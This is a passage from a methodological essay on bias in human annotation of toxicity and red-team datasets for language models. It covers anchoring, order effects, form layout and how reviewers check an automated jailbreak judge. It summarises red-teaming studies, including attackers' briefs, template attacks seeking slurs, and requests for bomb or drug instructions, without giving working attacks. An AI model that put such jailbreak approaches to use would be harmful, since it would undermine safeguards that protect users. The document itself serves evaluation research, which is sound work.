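Arhin and colleagues tried to separate these standards. They relabelled 100 texts from each of three toxicity datasets, giving each text three labels. The strict label depended only on whether certain words appeared. The relaxed label depended on whether a text that was offensive under the strict standard could ever be considered normal. The group label depended on whether it could be considered normal if said by a member of the group it mentions.

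The labels changed with the standard. The relaxed and group labels agreed fairly well, while the strict labels differed much more from the originals. This suggests that asking annotators to imagine a speaker from the group may partly work as a general instruction to be lenient. The evidence is thin because the researchers were the annotators, with five labelling two of the datasets and three labelling the other.

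### Comparing labels with informed judgements

A cue that supplies knowledge should bring ordinary annotators' labels closer to those of people who already have that knowledge. Suppose a panel of people who know AAE well considers 20 of 100 AAE tweets offensive. Annotators without the cue mark 43 as offensive, including 18 of the panel's 20, so they agree with the panel on 73 tweets. Annotators with the cue mark 30, about the same drop as in the race condition.

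If those 30 still include 18 of the panel's 20, the cue has mostly removed false alarms, and agreement rises to 86 tweets. If they include only eight of the 20, the cue has mostly made annotators miss offensive tweets, and agreement falls to 66. Sap and colleagues report how far the "offensive" labels fell, but not how the remaining labels compared with such a panel's judgement, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

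A simpler check is whether the cue changes only the labels it is relevant to. Learning that an author is probably Black is a reason to reconsider whether "I saw his ass yesterday" is offensive, but not whether "You are a moron" is. If "offensive" labels fell equally for both, annotators would just be more lenient in general. This check doesn't need a panel, though someone still has to decide which tweets the cue is relevant to.

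Finding the right panel is hard because people who belong to a group are not necessarily informed about it. Wang and colleagues describe one image, from a prompt that involved the n-word, that every Black annotator called safe and every other annotator called unsafe. Experience seems to have mattered in this case, though the image probably had only about six Black raters, since each image received roughly 32 ratings.

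Most of the differences between groups in that study were less clear-cut. White annotators showed a larger gap than non-white annotators between their scores for themselves and their scores for others. This difference barely changed when Wang and colleagues removed the images related to race or nationality, so special knowledge of how images depict one's own group can't explain much of it.

The panel's members may also disagree, and a majority vote would then hide a real dispute behind a single "right" answer. They can't read the primed instructions first, or they might agree with the cued annotators only because both groups had learned the same rule. Sometimes it isn't clear whose judgement should count. If a tweet in AAE insults women, people who know the dialect can explain what the words mean, but the women it insults have at least as good a claim to say whether it is offensive.

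Automated tools are a poor substitute for a panel. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 models rated texts in African American English (AAE) as more toxic than texts in standard English. Arhin and colleagues compared their new labels with scores from Perspective, among other tools. But Sap and colleagues had found that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to tweets with more markers of AAE, so agreement with Perspective is weak evidence that a label is right.

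The test is even harder to apply to a chatbot's output. An author's background can make a reclaimed slur acceptable, but a chatbot has no such background, so a panel would first have to decide whether the excuse applies. For a reply about weapons, the informed judges would be specialists. A chemist could say whether the steps would work, but has no special authority to decide whether a reply with unworkable steps still counts as harmful.

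## The order of items and the layout of the screen

An item can change how annotators label the next one, even though it usually gives them no information about it. A note about dialect, by contrast, may give them knowledge they need. Labels can also change with an item's position in a long session and with the way a form divides its questions between screens.

### Contrast and assimilation

Labelling can produce the same contrast and assimilation effects as survey questions. Contrast may make a vague bomb recipe look mild after several detailed ones. Assimilation could occur when an annotator who has just chosen "Harmful" four times starts from that answer on the next item and changes it only if there is a reason to. The anchor is then the annotator's own earlier answer rather than a model's.

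Much of the evidence comes from research on search engines, whose developers pay people to judge how well documents answer a query. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, controlled the quality of the first 20 documents each judge saw, then compared ratings of the next 28. Judges who had started with poor documents gave ratings about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale than judges who had started with good ones. This contrast effect is called threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set the standard for later ones.

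Other researchers have found assimilation. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) compared the first label in each session with the later ones, using more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If the first label was "bad", later labels were 9 per cent more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14 per cent less likely to be "perfect". If the first label was "perfect", later ones were 47 per cent more likely to be "perfect".

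How quickly the effect faded is better evidence of anchoring than this pattern alone. A generous judge could produce the pattern by rating everything highly, but that leniency wouldn't wear off after ten documents. The second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely to, and some time after the tenth, labels matched the first no more often than by chance.

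Thomas and colleagues suggest that people start from their judgement of an earlier document and adjust for the differences they notice, which could explain both results. A small or subtle difference would leave the new label close to the old one, while an obvious difference could push it away. By the same reasoning, a clumsy scam message might get the same label as a scam message just before it, but a milder label after a bomb recipe. This prediction is based on search ratings, and harm labels may not behave the same way.

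At least one annotator has reported a contrast effect in their own scoring. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

Automated judges can show contrast too if they score several items in one prompt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, gave four language models the same moderately relevant passages after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. The models mostly gave lower scores after the highly relevant passages, but Llama 2 70B did the opposite in the longest batches. All four models are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently. A team can avoid the problem by giving the judge each item in a separate prompt, which isn't possible with people.

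### A borderline reply after severe or harmless ones

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team randomly divides 400 annotators into four groups of 100. Each group judges the bank message from the invented screen, with a blank where the link would go, after a different set of red-team transcripts.

| What the group judged first | Annotators who then mark the bank message "Harmful" |
|---|---|
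| 10 severe transcripts | 35 of 100 |
| 10 harmless transcripts | 55 of 100 |
| 10 transcripts, half severe and half harmless | 46 of 100 |
| 100 transcripts, half severe and half harmless | 40 of 100 |

The first two groups differ by 20 points on an identical message, in the direction that contrast predicts. Assimilation would have made the first group's figure higher than the second's. If three annotators vote on each item, a majority would call the message harmful 28 per cent of the time after severe transcripts and 57 per cent after harmless ones.

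Both effects may be present, in which case the 20 points are what remains after they partly cancel out. The team could learn more by having another group read the severe transcripts without labelling them. Those annotators could still compare the bank message with what they had read, but they would have no run of "Harmful" answers to continue.

The last two groups saw the same mix of transcripts and differed only in how many they judged. Fatigue could explain the drop from 46 to 40, if tired annotators read less carefully and fall back on the easiest answer. On a form with "Harmful" already selected, the easiest answer would be to leave it selected, so fatigue would probably raise the number of harm labels instead.

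Habituation could also explain it, since the hundredth threat an annotator reads may seem less alarming than the first. To separate habituation from fatigue, the team could add a group that judges 100 harmless transcripts and compare it with the group that judged ten. Reading 100 harmless transcripts can tire annotators but shouldn't get them used to threats. Tired annotators should also answer faster and miss more check questions, while habituated annotators may still read every word.

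A more benign possibility is that annotators mark too many items harmful at first and then learn what counts as harmful. The rate of harm labels would fall in the same way, but the later labels would be better. Only a comparison with careful judgements made outside the session could show whether this happens.

### Long sessions and late nights

Beck and his co-authors ran an experiment, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), which forms part of Beck's thesis. They found that annotators became significantly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more items, but the effect was small.

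A small effect per item can add up. If the rate of harm labels fell by a tenth of a percentage point with each item (an invented figure), it would be five points lower after 50 items. Aroyo and colleagues' raters each judged 350 conversations, but the same rate of decline can't be assumed over that many items because it may level off.

Bing's judges gave higher scores as a session went on, by about one point per hour on a 100-point scale. Their scores also varied less and took less time to give. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges found it easier to assume a document was adequate than to check it, although the interface may also have made the buttons for good scores easier to click. Fewer hate labels and higher quality scores could both result from annotators no longer finding faults. But late at night, scores fell the longer people worked, so tiredness doesn't always make judges more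 generous.

Familiarity also affected scores, which rose by half a point on average each time a judge saw another page from the same website. Similarly, red-team annotators who repeatedly see the same jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safeguards) might come to find its results less alarming.

The hour of the day mattered more than any of this. Average scores by hour ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. The pattern remained after Thomas and colleagues accounted for which judges were working. They usually see a difference of at most a few points between two versions of the search engine, so labelling one before dawn and the other at lunchtime could decide which looks better.

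In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures dropped by about 1.5 points almost overnight, although it normally varied by about 0.1 from day to day. The drop came mostly from judges in a few countries, and it disappeared when the company collected new labels. A major religious festival had begun at about the same time, so the judges may have been tired or hungry, but nobody interviewed them to find out. These judges were trained, regularly audited and paid by the hour. A safety team with less experienced annotators would probably see larger swings, and could easily mistake one for a change in its model.

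### One screen or several

In the experiment for *Annotation Sensitivity*, Christoph Kern and colleagues varied only the layout of the form. They recruited 917 people on Prolific to decide whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples, and each labelled up to 50 tweets using one of five randomly assigned designs. Three people in each design labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

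| Screen design | Labels of "offensive language" | Labels of "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

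The fourth design produced a quarter more hate speech labels than the first, from the same tweets and definitions. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators could select both boxes, but some may have selected one and moved on. Seeing the two options together may also have made them think too hard about the difference between hateful and merely offensive. The hate speech box always came first, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the boxes reversed, which would have let them estimate the effect of the order.

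In the last two designs, annotators gave each label more often when they were asked about it on their first pass through the tweets. Fatigue could explain this, but by the second pass they had also read every tweet once and answered a related question about it, so habituation or contrast between the two questions could have contributed.

Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual tweets. Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of designs and found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. The layout can't explain all of this disagreement, since different people labelled the tweets in each design. A second group using an identical form would have shown how much disagreement to expect from changing the people alone.

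They then trained copies of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each design. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. Tested on labels from all five designs, the models trained on single-screen labels averaged 0.772 for offensive language, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for models trained on labels from the other designs. For hate speech, the range was 0.681 to 0.704. Models did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from another.

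These differences in accuracy are small, but the models' predictions differed more. For offensive language, models trained on the four multi-screen designs agreed closely with each other (alphas of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the model trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). Training had removed much of the disagreement between individual annotators, but not the effect of the single screen. A red-team form that lists "Harmful output" and "Attack succeeded" as boxes on one screen could similarly lead annotators to tick only one, and a classifier trained on their labels could learn to do the same.

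When annotators compare two texts side by side, the side each text is on can affect which one they prefer. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained judges two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32 per cent preferred it, compared with 21 per cent when it was on the right. Among experienced judges comparing ordinary pages, being on the left increased a page's share of preferences by only about 2 per cent. Even that could skew the results if a developer always shows the new model's reply on the left. Showing each pair both ways round would balance out the effect.

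Adding a step to the form can also raise harm ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators whose task included a step to draw out their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for 44 annotators whose task did not. The gap was 0.28 points among annotators with relevant experience and 0.40 among the rest, though the first group should have shown the larger gap if the step worked only by helping people use that experience. The difference between the two gaps may be chance, but the result leaves open the possibility that the step primed people to look for harm whether or not they had relevant experience.

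### What random ordering can and cannot do

Random ordering gives every item the same chance of following a severe one. If all annotators worked through the same fixed list, the bank message might always come straight after a bomb recipe, and adding annotators would only repeat the bias. When each annotator has a separate random order, the message follows severe items for some and harmless ones for others, so much of the bias in its ratings averages out.

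Giving each annotator a different random order can increase disagreement. The annotators for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* each had their own random order, and the paper gives this as a possible reason for some of the differences in their scores. Low agreement in a randomly ordered safety dataset could therefore come partly from the ordering. With only three annotators per item, averaging also removes order effects only roughly, because all three may happen to see the bank message after something severe.

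Random ordering does not remove the average shift caused by the mix of items in a batch. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the item just before the bank message affects how annotators label it, and that the invented rates still apply, so 35 per cent mark the message harmful after a severe transcript and 55 per cent after a harmless one. One model often fails badly, so 80 per cent of the transcripts in its batch are severe and the rest are harmless. In random order, annotators will mark the message harmful 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 55 = 39 per cent of the time. A safer model's batch has only 20 per cent severe transcripts, so annotators will mark the same message harmful 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 55 = 51 per cent of the time.

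The more dangerous model's borderline replies would look milder, and the measured gap between the two models would shrink. Reshuffling each batch would not help. If the team combined the two batches, and they were the same size, half of the transcripts would be severe and the message would get 45 per cent whichever model had written it. That would make the comparison fair, but the 45 per cent would still depend on which models the team tested together.

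The same limit applies to fatigue and habituation. A random order gives every item an equal chance of coming late in the session, but if annotators miss more harm when they are tired, the dataset as a whole will still contain too few harm labels.

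## How cues enter red-team datasets

A red-team record contains several judgements made in sequence. An attacker follows a brief, states an aim and rates the result. Other people may then read the transcript, a model may score it, and a final reviewer may settle disputed cases. Each judgement can influence the next if the next annotator sees it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) documents most of these steps for 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's language models, so its dataset is a good place to look for cues.

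### The attacker's brief

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Their instructions were to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive and harmful things, to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to keep to one topic per attack. The instructions also included some example topics. Before each conversation, the attacker wrote a short description of the planned attack.

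The instructions given to red-teamers may have influenced which harms ended up in the dataset. When reviewers tagged a sample by topic, the two most common tags were "Discrimination & injustice" and "Hate speech & offensive language", which match the request for offensive remarks. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write computer code, and Ganguli and colleagues note that the instructions could have mentioned such attacks. But everyone got the same instructions, and insults may be the easiest harm to think of, so it's impossible to tell from the dataset how much the wording mattered.

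The written aim can act as an anchor when the attacker judges the result. An attacker who set out to "get bank customers to hand over passwords" might call the bank message from the invented screen half a success because it contains no link. Another who wanted "anything a scammer could use" might call the same message a complete success. Both ratings could be accurate about the attack, but they would mislead anyone using them to measure the message's harm.

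### The attacker's own rating

After each message, the attacker saw two possible replies from the model and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" and left the decision to the attacker. The choice is relative, so when the model refuses twice, one refusal still goes into the data as the more harmful reply.

After the conversation, the attacker rated their success at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and attackers reported success about 35 per cent of the time. They also answered questions about how harmful and how actionable the replies were, but the team saw no clear signal in those answers and did not report them.

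The team removed one strong cue by assigning attackers to models at random and not telling them which model they had. An attacker who knew that a model had extra safety training might have expected to fail and rated borderline replies accordingly.

About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, so one person's habits could affect hundreds of ratings. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, with the term starting with a given letter, and changed only the group and the letter. After dozens of nearly identical attacks, a person may repeat an earlier rating instead of judging the new reply.

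Some attackers may also have been unable to tell whether they had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the people who asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine had the expertise to evaluate the answers. Without it, an attacker has to rely on signs such as a confident tone or how closely the reply resembles what they asked for. Some attackers tried to extract private information, and the models sometimes gave addresses that appear not to exist. An attacker who didn't check the address could easily have counted the reply as a success.

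### What the reviewers knew

Because self-ratings are subjective, Ganguli and colleagues had other people review 1,000 transcripts, or about 2.6 per cent of the dataset. They drew 500 at random from attacks on each of two versions of their largest model. Three reviewers rated each transcript on the same 0-to-4 scale.

| Raters | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | Five points | 0.32 |
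| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

The team described this as poor to fair agreement. Part of the increase between the first two rows comes from the measure, because Fleiss's kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 0 and 4. Merging the points removes minor disagreements such as 3 versus 4, but a cue that raises a rating from 2 to 3 then turns a failure into a success, while one that raises it from 0 to 1 doesn't change the result.

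Reviewers agreed with one another more than they agreed with the attacker. If agreement expected by chance was the same with and without the attackers, the last two rows imply a kappa of about 0.43 between an attacker and a reviewer, compared with 0.55 between two reviewers. Kappa doesn't show whether the attackers' ratings were higher or lower than the reviewers'.

Reviewers read the transcript, including the attacker's messages, so they could usually work out the aim. In their account of the task, Ganguli and colleagues do not say whether reviewers also saw the attacker's description or self-rating. Their account includes other possible cues, listed in the left column below. The effects in the right column are inferred, since the study did not test them.

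| What the review task included | How it might have influenced ratings |
|---|---|
| A question about how successful the attacker was at making the assistant "say something bad" | Reviewers knew that every transcript was an attack and may have looked for signs of success |
| A preview of the harmful text, with the option to skip the conversation | The preview could set expectations for the rest, and skipping could leave the most upsetting transcripts to less sensitive people |
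| Up to two topic tags, from a list of 20, for the harm the attack was meant to elicit | Thinking about the attacker's intention could affect the rating of the model's reply |
| A shared Slack channel with other reviewers and the research staff | Discussing examples could bring reviewers' standards closer together |

The preview and the Slack channel were meant to protect reviewers from the effects of disturbing material, so removing them to get cleaner labels could hurt people.

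The attackers may have rated differently because their own aims had primed them, but any of three other differences between the groups could also explain the gap in agreement. Most attackers came from Mechanical Turk, while all the reviewers came from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. The attackers also knew what they had been trying to do, and the reviewers could compare notes with one another.

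### An automated judge trained on attackers' choices

Ganguli and colleagues also scored every attack with a model trained on the attackers' choices between pairs of replies. The training data came from the 17,739 attacks on one version of the largest model. The scoring model rated each reply in the context of the preceding conversation, and the team used the lowest score in each conversation as its main measure of harm.

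On one of the paper's main questions, the judge's scores and the attackers' ratings led to different conclusions. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger according to the judge's scores, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The paper points out that this training rewarded replies for scoring well with the same judge, so good scores were expected. The attackers' ratings don't have this problem, but each attacker measured success against a different aim.

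The judge could also have learned any bias that the brief gave the attackers. If the request for offensive remarks led them to treat rudeness as worse than quiet help with fraud, the judge would learn the same preference, and its agreement with the attackers would look like confirmation. The judge's scores did tend to agree with the attackers' self-ratings, but they varied widely among attacks with the same self-rating.

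The team also used the judge to score the attackers' written aims. The main results held when the team controlled for these scores, each attacker's general ability, and the site they came from. This makes it less likely that some models looked worse only because they faced more harmful aims. The analysis doesn't measure the effect of writing an aim before rating the result, because every attacker had to write one.

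### A blind second look at disputed labels

More recent projects use human labels to check an automated judge, then ask people to recheck the cases where the two disagree. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at the research organisation FAR.AI. The judge combined three scores from a small OpenAI model and counted an attack as successful only if the reply complied with the request, stayed on the attacker's goal and contained enough items from a list of harmful content.

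Five members of FAR.AI's own red team labelled 600 replies. They first practised on ten shared examples, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. One person then labelled each reply, and a second person also labelled a fifth of them. Agreement between the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.80.

Their instructions required annotators to consider the attacker's aim when judging whether an attack had succeeded. If the attacker asked for a tool to knock a website offline and the model supplied a working page for stealing passwords, the attack counted as a failure. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* instead had annotators score only the safety of the reply, so knowing the attacker's aim could bias them. They would presumably have called the password page unsafe.

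FAR.AI's annotators also had to judge a reply by more than its opening words, because a reply that starts with "Sorry" could still be a successful jailbreak and one that starts with "Sure, here's how" could be a failure. These words are part of the reply, so they aren't strictly a cue, but they could anchor a hurried annotator much as a suggested label would.

The annotators and the judge disagreed on 84 of the 600 replies. In 74 cases only the annotator called the attack successful, and in the other ten only the judge did. Reviewers then relabelled all 84. They saw only the request and the reply, not the original label, the judge's verdict or the type of disagreement.

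| Type of disagreement | Replies relabelled | Labels changed | Judge's error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed success | 74 | 16 | 28.5%, then 23.6% |
| False alarm | 10 | 2 | 2.9%, then 2.3% |

About one label in five changed in each group. This doesn't suggest that the first annotators, all professional attackers, were too quick to label attacks successful, but ten false alarms are too few to rule it out. The changes still mattered for individual models. In a random sample of 100 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the first annotators had labeled five successful, and the blind reviewers rejected all five.

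These changes don't measure the effect of hiding a cue. Timm and colleagues do not say whether the first annotators could see the judge's verdict. A second look at hard cases would have changed some labels anyway, and no comparison group relabelled the disputed replies with the original labels visible.

The procedure could also raise agreement with the judge but not lower it. With two possible labels, changing a disputed label always made it match the judge's, and agreement rose from 86 to 89 per cent. The paper does not report a second review of the 516 replies on which the annotator and the judge had agreed. If reviewers had changed 18 of those, or 3.5 per cent, the gain would have disappeared.

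A change of that size is plausible. If the replies with two labels had the same share of successes as the rest, a kappa of 0.80 means that two annotators disagreed on about 10 per cent of them. The 516 were probably easier than average, but a red-teamer with a few years of experience can still mislabel easy cases.

### Models that decide what people review

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* uses model scores to choose which human scores to check in its benchmark of 11,100 replies. One annotator scores a reply's risk from 1 to 10, and GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model score it separately. If the highest and lowest of the three scores are more than two points apart, two more annotators score the reply without seeing the models' scores. Otherwise, the first annotator's score stands.

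Annotators were told to put borderline replies in the middle of the scale and rely on the review procedure to catch any that needed another look. But middle scores are the least likely to be far enough from the models' scores to trigger a review. For example, if the annotator gives a reply 4 and the models give it 5 and 6, the reply isn't reviewed because the scores span only two points, even though 4 means safe and 6 means suspicious on the benchmark's scale. A 3 from the annotator would have triggered a review.

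Hiding the scores protects the second annotators from anchoring, but GPT-4o still affects the labels because it helps decide which ones people reconsider. GPT-4o is also among the judges that the benchmark evaluates. The review can correct an annotator's mistake if it puts the score far from GPT-4o's, but a mistake that the annotator shares with both GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model stays in the labels and counts against any other judge that scores the reply correctly.

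GPT-4o's kappa with the final labels is about 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the best version of the paper's method. The way cases were selected for review may account for some of this small lead, in which case the paper's method compares better with GPT-4o than these figures show.

### Endorsing a supplied label

A dataset's builders can also label a prompt before any model has answered it. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generated prompts in up to 60 languages by removing the dangerous terms from a harmful request and filling the gaps with new ones. They labelled the resulting prompt harmful if the new terms were dangerous, and benign if they were innocent. The question "How do I hide cocaine from my flatmates?" could become "How do I hide a birthday cake from my flatmates?"

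Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages, all safety experts, made 600 judgements about a sample of the prompts. They agreed with 91 per cent of the harmful labels but only 65 per cent of the benign ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore warn that their benign prompts may make models seem to refuse harmless requests more often than they do.

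Asking experts to endorse a label is a weaker test than asking them to label from scratch. An expert may accept a harmful label on a doubtful prompt, even if they would have called the prompt benign without seeing that label. The experts rejected 35 per cent of the benign labels, but this doesn't show that they were equally critical of the harmful ones. People who know they are checking a safety dataset may expect to find harm, which would make them more likely to accept harmful labels and reject benign ones.

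The endorsement rates don't show whether the supplied labels influenced the experts. The percentages would be the same if the experts had ignored the labels and found 91 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other harmful.

### Errors that a review of disagreements misses

Checking only the disagreements has the same weakness as dependent verification of occupation codes, because it relies on the first annotators to notice the judge's errors. Suppose again that 100 of the judge's 1,000 labels are wrong, and that annotators who can see them accept 50 of the wrong ones. This time they also reject 30 of the 900 right ones. The second review then covers 80 disagreements but not the 50 wrong labels the annotators accepted.

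Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, they can only restore the 30 correct verdicts and confirm the 50 errors, so the team records an error rate of 5 per cent instead of 10. A perfect review repairs all the overcorrection and none of the undercorrection. In general,

recorded error rate = true error rate × (1 − undercorrection).

Blind first labels would leave fewer errors, as independent coding does. If blind annotators are also wrong on 10 per cent of replies, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's, the figures are:

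| | Annotators saw the judge's verdict | Annotators labelled blind |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors that the annotators shared | 50 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts that the annotators rejected | 30 | 90 |
| Cases sent to review | 80 | 180 |
| Judge's error rate after a perfect review | 5% | 9% |
| Wrong labels left in the dataset | 50 | 10 |

Blind annotators make more mistakes at first (100 instead of 80), but the review corrects 90 of them and only 30 of the other group's.

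Under the formula, a judge can also seem to improve by becoming more persuasive. If a new version adds confident explanations and annotators then accept 70 of its 100 errors, the recorded error rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent, although the judge is no more accurate. If most of its errors are missed jailbreaks, the team will also underestimate how often attacks succeed.

Timm and colleagues' blind second pass prevents the judge's verdict from influencing the reviewer of a disputed case, but it can't correct an error that the first annotator already accepted. Whether their first annotators accepted any such errors depends on what they saw on the screen during the first pass.

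### What the case for bias rests on

None of these four projects randomly varied a cue while people labelled red-team data. Ganguli and colleagues gave all attackers the same brief, and the reviewers of disputed cases in the two later projects all worked without the model's scores. The argument that cues have biased red-team labels therefore relies on records of the cues and experiments on other tasks. In the closest randomised experiment, by Kern and colleagues, the form's layout changed how often annotators labelled the same tweets as hate speech. Shi and colleagues used safety questions and found that people with a model's help often shared its mistakes, but they did not show that they had assigned the help at random.

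Similar effects seem plausible in red-team labelling, because the attackers in 2022 had no definition of harm, some may have lacked the expertise to check what they got, and outsiders often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. On the other hand, a cue is unlikely to change the rating much when a model gives detailed help with a crime. FAR.AI's annotators also had written rules and agreed fairly well. The size of any bias probably depends on how many replies are borderline. Attackers mostly chose 0 or 4, as if the result were obvious, but their low agreement with reviewers suggests that many replies were borderline.

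The interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* may help explain why so little of this research focuses on labels. Of the 22 practitioners interviewed, 20 treated red-teaming as a search for prompts that work, and only two treated it as classifying content against predefined labels. These 20 wanted to find many varied attacks efficiently, but they measured progress by the attack success rate, so someone or something still had to decide which attacks had worked. Most of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so large AI companies may have different priorities.

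Ten of the practitioners had reused existing datasets without revising them, and so had also accepted the conditions under which people made the labels. The same paper lists the 2022 Anthropic dataset among four widely used ones. That dataset's datasheet lists the attackers' ratings and the reviewers' topic tags, but not the reviewers' ratings of success. A researcher who uses the published rating as the label relies on the person who wrote the aim, carried out the attack and judged the result.

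## What a cued label measures

A red-team rating depends on how harmful the reply was, what the annotator saw, who the annotator was, and chance. Researchers who reuse the rating usually treat it as a measure of harmfulness alone. With a simple model, a team can separate these influences and see which ones it can reduce by hiring more annotators.

### The parts of a label

Suppose annotators score the severity of replies from 0 to 100. Each score is then

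score = construct + effect of the cue + annotator's own leaning + random error.

The construct is the property the score should measure, here severity. An annotator's leaning is a tendency to score more harshly or leniently than other people, and random error includes slips such as misreading a word.

Averaging scores partly cancels out differences in annotators' harshness, along with their random errors. If harshness has a standard deviation of 12 points across annotators and random errors have a standard deviation of 16, a single score has a standard deviation of √(12² + 16²) = 20 points around its expected value. The average of n annotators' scores has a standard deviation of 20/√n, which is 10 points for four annotators and 2 points for 100.

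The bias from a cue that everyone sees does not shrink as annotators are added. If the bank message deserves a 45 and a suggested score raises every annotator's score by 10, the average approaches 55. A hundred annotators will give a more precise figure than four, but it will be just as biased.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked the same 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Everyone saw a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 rating, and a question about trafficking children across borders as an example of 100. Next to child trafficking, a request for help with fraud may have looked mild. The examples may also have helped people use the scale in the same way. Even with 100 ratings per prompt, the study can't separate these effects, because nobody rated the prompts without the examples.

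The model leaves out some complications. Annotators' leanings cancel out only if the annotators resemble the people whose judgement the team wants, so 100 lenient annotators will still give a lenient average. A cue can also affect some items more than others. A cue that added 10 points to every reply's score would leave the ranking unchanged, but showing annotators a judge's verdicts raises some scores and lowers others, which can change the ranking.

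### Majority votes and agreement

Majority voting probably enlarged the effect of GPT-4's suggestions on the New York quotations, and adding more voters can enlarge such an effect further. Suppose each annotator has a 0.4 chance of calling a reply harmful, and a cue raises it to 0.6. If they answer independently, the chance p for each annotator gives a majority of five the following chance of saying "harmful":

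10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This is 0.32 when p is 0.4, and 0.68 when p is 0.6. The gap continues to widen as the team grows:

| Annotators voting | Majority says "harmful" without the cue | Majority says "harmful" with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

Majority voting makes labels fairly resistant to cues on clear cases but very sensitive to them on borderline ones. If a cue raises each annotator's chance of labelling a clearly harmless item "harmful" from 0.05 to 0.15, a five-person majority will still label it "harmful" less than 3 per cent of the time.

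Agreement between annotators may not reveal a cue's effect. If each annotator independently labels a reply harmful with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A cue that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses the likely majority but leaves agreement at 0.52. A stronger cue that raises p from 0.4 to 0.8 increases agreement to 0.68, but if the reply is actually harmless, the share of correct labels falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

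One way to describe the loss is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the Kish formula from survey statistics gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

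More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli gave the methods access to the correct answers.

The formula also applies to human annotators, but the correlation of 0.391 doesn't, because it comes from models that had seen no common suggestion. If a suggested label gave annotators' errors a correlation of only 0.2, five annotators would be worth 2.8 independent votes and 100 would be worth 4.8.

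### Bias and reasonable updating

An annotator who changes their mind after seeing a cue may be right to do so. Suppose an annotator thinks a reply has a 0.4 probability of being harmful, then learns that an automated judge has called it harmful. The judge flags 80 per cent of harmful replies and 20 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73.

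An annotator who ignored the verdict would waste useful evidence, but one who moved to 0.9 would be overreacting. If the judge flagged harmful and harmless replies equally often, any movement toward its verdict would be bias. To tell these cases apart, a team needs to know how well the judge separates harmful from harmless replies, as well as how much the labels changed.

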